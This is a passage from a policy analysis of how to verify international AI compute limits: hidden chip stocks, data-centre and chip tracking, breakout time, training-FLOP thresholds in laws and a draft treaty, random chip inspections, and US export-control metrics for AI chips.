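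The number of data centres to check grows quickly as the size threshold falls. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though they thought this was probably an undercount because it missed some corporate and Chinese sites. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW. If one team could inspect 100 sites a year, checking every site above 10 MW would take 3 to 13 team-years, and checking every site above 0.1 MW would take 100 to 300. Inspectors would also need a list of data centres, which electricity records don't readily supply because millions of American businesses use about as much power as a site with the equivalent of 100 H100s. Some proposed limits are even lower, and one draft treaty would require owners to register as few as 16 H100s.

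A threshold set in megawatts also allows more compute each year. Ten megawatts will run about 10,000 H100s, or enough of the newer GB200 racks to provide about 12,000 H100e. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 27% a year, the same power will support twice as much compute in three years, so a site can become more capable without becoming easier to detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess one site at a time, which makes small sites look safer for an evader than they are. Someone who wanted 100,000 H100e in sites of 1,000 would need a hundred sites. If each had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the probability that all hundred stayed secret would be 0.6%. The real chances would be correlated, but a hundred sites still need more staff and deliveries than one. The added risk matters little if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, because an evader would then need only one such site.

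### Tracking chips instead of buildings

In a study of verification written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres. They expect covert sites to be hard to find, and they think better distributed training methods will let developers train a model across many sites, making the size of any one site less important. Chips are also closer to the activity a treaty would regulate, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would still monitor data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

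Tracking begins with locating each chip, either at the factory or through declarations that inspectors check in person. Inspectors then have to make sure the chip stays there. They could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if the host country let them in. A less intrusive method would use servers around the world to send the chip signals and time its replies, which would verify roughly where it is. This works only if the chip can protect the secret key that identifies it, which Scher and Thiergart think would probably require better security than current chips have.

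Tracking new chips can stop the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If every new chip goes from a known factory to a monitored site, inspectors only have to find the chips sold before the agreement began.

Rapid growth helps inspectors trace that old stock because, at recent rates, most of the world's compute will have shipped in the two years before the treaty. Sales records will be fresh, and most buyers will still be in business. But growth also means that each untraced percentage point represents more compute. If 5% is untraced, inspectors would miss 1 million H100e in a stock of 20 million, but 10 million in a stock of 200 million. Starting the inventory earlier would therefore leave less compute untraced, even if inspectors missed the same percentage.

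Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden capacity will be the first part of enforcement to fail. Preventing misuse of monitored chips and keeping new chips inside the system also get more expensive, but neither depends on finding an unknown building. Most of the eight proposals they reviewed focused more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones.

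### What several layers of inspection add

Researchers have proposed combining six layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. One layer uses security functions built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

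The first three layers apply to chips that inspectors already know about. Even for those chips, power measurements set only a loose limit on how much hidden work declared sites could do. Undeclared chips have no monitoring devices attached, so inspectors depend on the human layers to find them. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, and note that they have strong precedents.

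How much the layers improve detection depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If each of the three human layers has a 50% chance of missing a covert project, and they fail independently, the project has a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a small and loyal staff, the project's chance of escaping is still 50%. An estimate that multiplies the layers' failure rates without accounting for shared causes of failure will overstate the chance of detection.

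No calculation can determine how large a remaining chance of hidden computing power is acceptable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections could have been used for spying as well as reassurance. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. An AI treaty would involve a similar bargain, because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also learn commercial and military secrets.

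### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a treaty partner could hide. It sets out Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and development continues under joint supervision. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, but the consequences it describes are meant as predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips.

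The authors consider a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. They estimate that it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, an 80% interval, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, which gives these amounts:

| Estimate | Share of 200 million | H100e |
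|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median, as one co-author summarises it | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Median, as a reader quotes it from the plan | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

The two medians would agree if the world had 300 million H100e by the time the deal took effect, which is plausible given the growth rate. An author also notes that the 1.5 million figure does not account for later detection. The scenario's figure of 500,000 is thus below the group's own central estimate of what China could divert.

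Summaries of the plan calculate percentages from other totals. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but applies the missing 1.5% to China's own stock. If China held a tenth of the 200 million H100e, 1.5% of its share would be 300,000 H100e, while 1.5% of the world's would be 3 million. Rodriguez and Cox say about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. This is compatible with the 15% that Epoch AI has located from public sources, but most of the assurance would have to come from declarations and inspections that do not exist yet.

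The range for Plan A also assumes far better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. Epoch AI estimates that 1.4% to 8% of the 20.2 million H100e produced through 2025 were smuggled, so the low end of its range equals the high end for Plan A. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plan, because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, whereas under Plan A the Chinese government would have promised to declare them and American inspectors could visit the sites. Still, anyone who doubts that enforcement would improve so much should use a number above 1.4%.

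### Why the authors think a small covert project would be slow

Plan A tolerates hundreds of thousands of hidden chips because the permitted projects would have so many more. About half of the 200 million H100 equivalents would go to AI research, 200 times the covert project's compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A treats compute as a main driver of progress and calculates that the covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

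One reader of the scenario was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived and the plan makes all AI research public. An author replied that the project would have very little compute, and that the plan deliberately improves the permitted AI systems more by adding compute than by inventing better algorithms. This limits how much a secret project can gain from the public research, because it can copy the algorithms but not the monitored chips.

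The reply is reasonable, and the ten-year figure is less extreme than it looks. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, a project with 1/200 as much would take 200 years to do a year's work. The estimate of more than a decade must therefore be based on the assumption either that progress depends less strongly on compute or that the covert project gets a good deal of help from published research. One author estimates that about 38% of the permitted projects' progress would leak in a usable form. The ten-year figure is sensitive to both assumptions, which are much harder to check than a chip count.

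The same co-author estimates a chance of about 20% that, in the deal's first ten years, a covert project would overtake the permitted projects or come close enough to force them to act. He estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal itself would break down or seriously weaken in that time.

Another critic thinks the authors worry too much about covert projects. He would prefer that the two countries dismantle the entire chip supply chain. He argues that governments willing to do that would be afraid of AI, so they might not try to cheat. He also gives espionage a better than 70% chance of exposing any covert project, which would probably lead to a military response. Another participant objected that frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat, because each could gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the agreed limit.

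One of Plan A's authors replied to the dismantling proposal that dismantling would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips gains little while the permitted projects have many millions. If everyone else has stopped, the same project can keep improving its algorithms for years without a competitor ahead of it. He was unsure which plan was better overall. Whether a hidden stock of a given size is dangerous can therefore depend on the treaty. The 500,000 H100e that Plan A tolerates could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over an hour at 50% utilisation, so a treaty that banned such runs could not tolerate a hidden stock that large.

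### The same question from Beijing

China would need the same assurance about the United States. One Plan A author thinks a covert American project could probably divert a similar share of the world's compute, though the group has analysed that case less closely.

Beijing would have some advantages in tracking American hardware, because American chip companies publish accounts, and journalists and local officials follow the construction of large data centres. But the American stock is much larger, so missing the same percentage would leave more hidden. If, for illustration, American owners held 14 million H100e and Chinese owners 1.8 million, missing 1.5% of each would leave 210,000 American-owned H100e hidden and 27,000 Chinese-owned.

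Each government could also get records that the other lacks. Washington can demand sales data from Nvidia, and Beijing can demand production data from Huawei and SMIC. A residual calculation that both sides trusted would need all of these records and a way to check that neither government had altered its own. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

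### Chips that wear out

The critic who favoured dismantling the supply chain also argued that AI chips mostly fail after about five years. A covert project that could not get replacements would then shrink. If chips fail at a constant rate and last L years on average, the number still working after t years is:

working chips = initial chips × e^(−t/L)

If chips last five years on average, a stock of 500,000 H100e would fall to about 184,000 after five years and 68,000 after ten. With Epoch AI's typical range of three to six years, between 18,000 and 94,000 would remain after ten years. These figures are only illustrative, because real failure rates depend on a chip's age and how hard its owner runs it.

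Wear usefully constrains a project that needs a decade but barely affects one that needs a month. Even 100 H100s with an average life of five years could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilisation before wearing out, enough for eight runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better algorithms can also offset the losses. A stock of chips with an average life of five years shrinks by about 18% a year. If the compute needed for a given model falls by more than a factor of 1.22 each year, the covert project becomes more capable even as its hardware fails. Scher and Thiergart use a factor of three, which is far higher. Chip lifetime would therefore limit a covert project's capability only if the treaty, or the project's own lack of compute, slowed algorithmic progress almost to a halt.

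### Breakout time

An adversary can also leave an agreement openly. Its breakout time is then the time it needs to rebuild the capacity it gave up under the agreement. Other parties have that long to respond by negotiating, restarting their own projects or using force.

The time depends mostly on what the treaty leaves intact. If the party keeps its monitored chips, it only has to expel the inspectors and get around any controls on the hardware. If it has no chips but still has factories, it can add new chips to a training run as they arrive. At a steady rate of production, the amount of computing then grows with the square of time:

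breakout time = restart delay + √(2 × training compute ÷ (chips per second × useful speed per chip))

Suppose China had given up all its AI chips but could resume production at the 880,000 H100e a year that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in 2026. The restart delay would be at least five months, the time it takes to turn a memory wafer into a finished AI chip. The table assumes 30% utilisation and, in the first row, no delay in removing the controls.

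| What the party still has | Time to complete 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to complete 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 2 hours | 8 days |
| Factories but no AI chips | 5 months | 7 months |
| Neither | Probably years | Probably years |

If an adversary has factories but no chips, it spends nearly all the time waiting for production to restart, so raising or lowering the training limit a hundredfold changes the total by less than two months. The estimate for rebuilding factories is a judgement based on how slowly new plants, such as XMC's memory line, have started up.

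Hidden chips can shorten breakout even if they are too few to win a race in secret. A country that surrendered its declared chips but kept 500,000 H100e would be in the first row of the table instead of the second. If inspectors needed three months to confirm a violation and agree on a response, they would have enough time in the second case but far too little in the first.

Plan A addresses open breakout by making the monitored chips easy to destroy. In the scenario, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China puts its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy its own hardware before the other could seize it. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Both countries would keep agreed reserves of chips elsewhere, in proportion to their strength before the deal, so that neither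 would have to start from nothing.

The arrangement is necessary because Plan A keeps adding compute during the slowdown. If the destruction failed, the countries would resume racing with far more hardware than they had when they signed. A treaty that stopped chip production would avoid that danger, but it would have to keep hidden stocks much smaller.

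## How the estimates set limits on training runs and clusters

Training thresholds in current laws, measured in FLOP, determine which developers owe duties to a regulator. A developer who crosses one may keep training, and the thresholds do not depend on how much compute an adversary could hide. Treaty proposals use the same unit to set a ban. A ban has to hold against someone who wants to break it, so its designers need to know how much hardware a violator could run and for how long.

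### Thresholds that trigger duties

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also amend this threshold and designate models with equivalent capabilities by its own decision, according to its *Article 51* page.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Since January 2026, anyone who trains a model above it has had to publish a transparency report and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular risk assessments, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

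New York's law uses the same two thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers could start registering in November, and that a similar law in Illinois begins in 2027. Stricter rules may follow. In late November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported an updated federal bill and proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

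The EU based its threshold on the size of leading models at the time. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) traces it to the technology of 2023. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, a year later, the most powerful systems had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. These thresholds could stay the same even if China had twice as many chips as analysts think, because they mostly cover well-known companies with published accounts.

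### How many models will cross them

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models it will cover by projecting the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 30 to 40% of it to training models for release and divide that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, so most of the growth in the forecast goes to models near the frontier.

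Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the cost of the largest training run instead. In the table, Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's ranges run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

| Date | Source | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Count in Kumar and Manning | about 30 | 2 |
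| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI | | 235 (61–528) |

If Epoch AI's median forecast grows at a steady rate between its two forecast dates, it reaches about 118 models at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's list of notable models. That list also omits many smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The forecasts should therefore be fairly accurate for a threshold near the frontier and too low for one far below it.

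Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise their thresholds. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Such a rule would keep a regulator's workload steady, but it could not serve as a ban, because each record-breaking run would raise the limit for the next one.

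### A treaty's ceiling and its cluster limit

Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors under an AI treaty would have to detect training runs above a permitted size and data centres above a permitted capacity. *Compute Thresholds*, an earlier proposal for preventing accidents during training, sets two limits, both on training runs. Inspectors would supervise runs above the lower limit, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default.

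*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors, who can monitor it |
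| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100e | Allowed only in a declared facility under monitoring |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose it because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The limit on further training is lower because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They have published many of these, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could try to limit how much people improve them.

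A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that much hardware. But a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips counts as about 20 H100e, which is over the limit, so a company that owned one would have to declare it. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities.

### How long each cluster would take

The training-compute relation connects the ceiling to the cluster limit. For 16 H100s at 50% utilisation, working with 16-bit numbers, a run at the ceiling would take:

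10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and other runs. The last column is for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known training runs in late 2025.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years | 2,000 years |
| 64 | 3.6 days | 1 year | 99 years | 495 years |
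| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years | 32 years |
| 500,000 | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 4.6 days | 23 days |

For 16 H100s, Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, half these times, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed. That assumption is right for their treaty because it counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. At the 43% utilisation that Patel and Nishball measured for 8-bit training, 16 H100s would reach the ceiling in about 2.3 years.

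The same relation gives the largest cluster that could not break the ceiling before inspectors found it:

largest safe cluster = ceiling ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × time until discovery)

If discovery takes a year, an evader needs 63 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP undetected. If inspectors could reliably find illegal clusters within a month, the evader would need about 770. A limit of 16 H100s therefore leaves a fourfold margin when discovery takes a year. That margin falls to twofold if the evader trains with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation.

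A state with a large hidden stock of chips could train far above the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. Plan A's covert project, for example, has 500,000 H100e, and a ceiling it could not exceed within a year would have to be about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above the largest known runs. The 10²⁴ ceiling would still bind everyone who trains on declared chips, and the cluster limit would hinder a small private evader. But neither limit would restrain a government with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips, so the ceiling can constrain a state only if inspectors can rule out such a stock.

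One member of MIRI's team has guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days. He hopes that searches and hardware failures would shrink this stock over time. The treaty would also ban research into better algorithms, so that a covert project could not use its chips much more efficiently.

### Whether 16 is too low

One reader of the proposal objected that 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to match the largest existing run, far longer than any ban would last. Since existing runs had not caused a catastrophe, he thought the treaty should allow larger clusters. He proposed limiting unmonitored clusters to a size that would need about 50 years to produce a frontier model, assuming that algorithms might become ten times as efficient. This gives a limit of about 64 H100s, which would take 495 years with current algorithms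 and about 50 with the better ones.

A member of the MIRI team replied that the treaty's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 5 × 10²⁶, and that this 500-fold difference explains most of the disagreement. With 64 H100s, an evader could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers. He also recommended using the 8-bit speed in the calculation.

The reply resolves the arithmetic but not whether the ceiling should be so low. The critic's allowance for algorithmic progress is too small for a long ban. If the compute needed for a given model kept falling threefold a year, a tenfold gain would take only about two years. After seven years, 16 H100s could match the largest run of 2025 with about a year of training, if they had enough memory. A limit of 16 or 64 H100s therefore depends on the treaty's research ban, and a fourfold change in the limit is equivalent to little more than a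 year of progress.

There are practical reasons not to set the limit below 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. They say even the 16-chip limit would be challenging to enforce, though the treaty might eventually need a limit of eight. The draft treaty also has to address the possibility that someone could link many clusters that are each below the limit.

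Another reader argued that enforceability should come first. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, 16 H100s could train it in three and a half hours, and no inspection system could prevent that. He thought governments should plan as if they will never have to enforce a limit that low. This is sensible advice for designing inspections, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model will not stay above that level just because governments couldn't enforce a lower limit.

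### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors can learn where chips are by counting clusters. To check whether declared chips are being used for a forbidden training run, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip save a record of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run produced each record. A single record from a forbidden run would be enough to prove a violation.

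The number of visits depends on how many chips the run would need. If the run takes H FLOP, each chip performs *a* FLOP a day and the run lasts T days, the cheat must use at least H ÷ (aT) chips. An H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year needs 32 chips. If these are hidden among a declared stock of C chips, a random visit has a 32 ÷ C chance of picking one of them.

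Shavit also allows for the chance that a guilty chip has no recent record. If chips save *f* records a day on average and inspectors want to catch the run within M days of its end, the number of chips to check in each period of M days is:

checks = (M ÷ T) × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fM)))

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run. With one record every ten days, a 30-day period and a 90% chance of success, the formula is close to a simpler one:

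checks per year ≈ 2.4 × what the whole stock could compute in a year ÷ H

The table gives Shavit's results for three models and adds the 10²⁴ ceiling.

| Forbidden run | H100s needed for a one-year run | Checks a year among 100,000 H100s | Checks a year among 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 7,600 | 764,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
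| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to inspect each chip. Shavit calculates that this tactic raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

Shavit estimated that inspectors could police training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide with 232,000 chip checks a year, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same formula, policing the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling across the 20 million H100e produced by the end of 2025 would take 1.5 million checks a year and about 1,500 inspectors.

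Even that number is too low for a strict ban. Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, because a record saved before the run passes H is not evidence of a violation. To catch runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to set H at half that figure, which doubles the staff to about 3,000. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% would double the staff again. But Shavit assumes the cheat uses every chip at full speed. At 50% utilisation, the cheat would need twice as many chips, and inspectors could make half as many checks.

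The inspectors' workload is proportional to the world's compute and inversely proportional to the limit. With 200 million H100e and the same limit, they would need ten times the staff. Shavit therefore thinks the method suits runs near the frontier, which will probably remain detectable with few samples.

Random checks also cover only the chips inspectors know about. Many chips already sold lack the security features needed for reliable records, and some owners would need exemptions for other kinds of scientific computing. Shavit notes that this unmonitored hardware limits how small a training run the system can reliably detect. An inspection plan therefore still depends on an estimate of hidden compute.

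### Planning for the median or the upper end

The choice between the middle and the top of an estimate matters when the two lead to different decisions. Suppose a treaty allowed supervised runs up to 10²⁸ FLOP, and inspectors expected to find any secret project within six months. A hidden stock of 1 million H100e, about the median for Plan A, would take 231 days to reach that ceiling at 50% utilisation, so inspectors would find it in time. A stock of 2.8 million, the upper end of the interval, would take 83 days and could finish before they found it. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the two stocks would take 33 and 12 minutes, both too short for inspectors to intervene, so it would make no practical difference which estimate was used.

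A high estimate of hidden compute does not always justify lowering the ceiling. Under a halt, the ceiling depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, so a larger hidden stock is a reason to search more. Under an agreement like Plan A, which lets supervised projects keep advancing, a larger hidden stock may be a reason to allow those projects more compute so that they stay ahead.

When a decision does turn on the percentile, the right choice depends on what each kind of error costs. If costs grow in proportion to the size of the error, a standard result from inventory planning applies:

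percentile to plan for = cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

If underestimating an adversary's hardware by one H100e is as bad as overestimating it by one, a planner should use the median estimate. If underestimating is 19 times as bad, the planner should use the 95th percentile, which is the upper end of a 90% interval. In Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025, the median is 660,000 and the 95th percentile is 1.6 million.

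If a government overestimated how much hardware an adversary could field, inspectors would intrude on more laboratories and companies than necessary. A government that insisted on very strict terms might also get no treaty at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that a ceiling set too low would forgo a huge amount of value. But the institute's team thinks a ceiling set too high could lead to human extinction, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

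Anyone who accepts that comparison will want a very high percentile, where the estimates are least reliable. If underestimating an adversary's hardware is 999 times as harmful as overestimating it, the limit should be based on the 99.9th percentile. For smuggled chips this would be about 3.5 million H100e if the estimate followed a lognormal distribution, but the evidence on smuggling provides almost no information about events that rare. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely would choose a much lower percentile from the same data. Better chip counts would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the models are.

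### How much margin to add and when to revise

The compute needed for a dangerous model is far more uncertain than the number of hidden chips. Developers can predict how a larger run will improve a model's ability to predict text, but that measure does not translate reliably into skills such as doing AI research. The predictions also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. A ceiling therefore needs a margin for ignorance and another for progress before the next revision:

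ceiling = lowest compute thought dangerous ÷ (yearly gain in efficiency ^ years until revision × safety factor)

Suppose negotiators decide that models slightly larger than the biggest of 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, might be dangerous. They expect two years to pass before they can revise the ceiling, and they add a safety factor of ten. The resulting ceiling depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve.

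| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16 times | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is close to the middle row. MIRI did not derive the number this way and describes it as a best guess that negotiators should revisit. A safety factor of ten is also a judgement. Increasing it adds far more work than lengthening a cipher key does, because each factor of ten requires ten times as many inspections.

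Delay before a treaty takes effect can erode the margin in its compute limit, because training becomes more efficient in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that would have needed 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at publication. The ceiling would no longer keep models below the level of DeepSeek-V3, one of its reference points.

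The MIRI team's 2025 judgement that frontier models were not yet dangerous also needs regular review. In November 2026, Hashim and colleagues described growing fears, prompted by evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI, that AI companies were close to systems that could train their own successors. If negotiators came to share those fears, the lowest dangerous figure in the formula would fall, even if no one had found a better algorithm.

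*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends pairing any threshold with a mechanism for updating it. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the ceiling or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. At the threefold rate, 30 days of progress lowers the compute needed by only about 9%, so a short delay does little harm. The greater danger is that either country could block a lower limit for years. Negotiators could reduce that risk by scheduling cuts that take effect automatically unless both countries agree to cancel them.

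Such a schedule should follow measured progress. Inspectors could help measure it by testing models trained in the monitored band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to see whether the same compute was producing better ones. If it was, someone would probably have broken the research ban.

Regulators may want to raise a disclosure threshold as the number of covered models grows, but a ban on a given capability has to tighten as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues note that the size of the clusters inspectors must monitor would fall at the same rate as the compute needed to reach that capability. If the limit starts at 16 H100s and falls to a third each year, it would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to start monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and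 perhaps impossible.

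## How the estimates set limits on chip exports

Unlike treaty inspectors, who start from the hardware an adversary already has, export officials try to keep the adversary from getting more. American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, therefore depend on estimates of how much a given chip would add to China's computing capacity and how much capacity China could produce without it.

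### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which give the same score:

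989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

When a chip's scores differ, the highest one counts. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia then reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 could calculate as fast as an H100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

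A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule. The law firm Thompson Hine (2023) summarises the changes as new chip parameters and extra measures against circumvention. BIS dropped the test of link speed, which put the A800 and H800 over the limit. But a limit on TPP alone would have left another gap. A designer could cut an H100 into four small chips of about 3,960 TPP each and sell them in sets of four. BIS therefore added a second measure:

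performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic die in square millimetres

The H100's die area is 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4. If the die were split into four equal chips, each would have the same density, and the rule would still cover it.

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Density at which it needs a licence |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
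| Below 1,600 | None |

A designer can lower a chip's density only by slowing it down without shrinking it, which wastes expensive silicon. Nvidia did this with the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's but a TPP of only 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Both numbers are just inside the limits in the third row.

### Why the H20 stayed legal

The 2023 measures left out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. When a model generates an answer, the chip must read all the parameters it uses for each new token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.5. The H100 does arithmetic much faster, but it needs 21 milliseconds because it reads only 3.35 terabytes a second.

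The ratio of the two bandwidths matches an estimate from IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. But this advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and then calculate the next token for many users together. In this example, the H100 becomes faster at about 44 simultaneous users, if one ignores the memory needed for each user's conversation.

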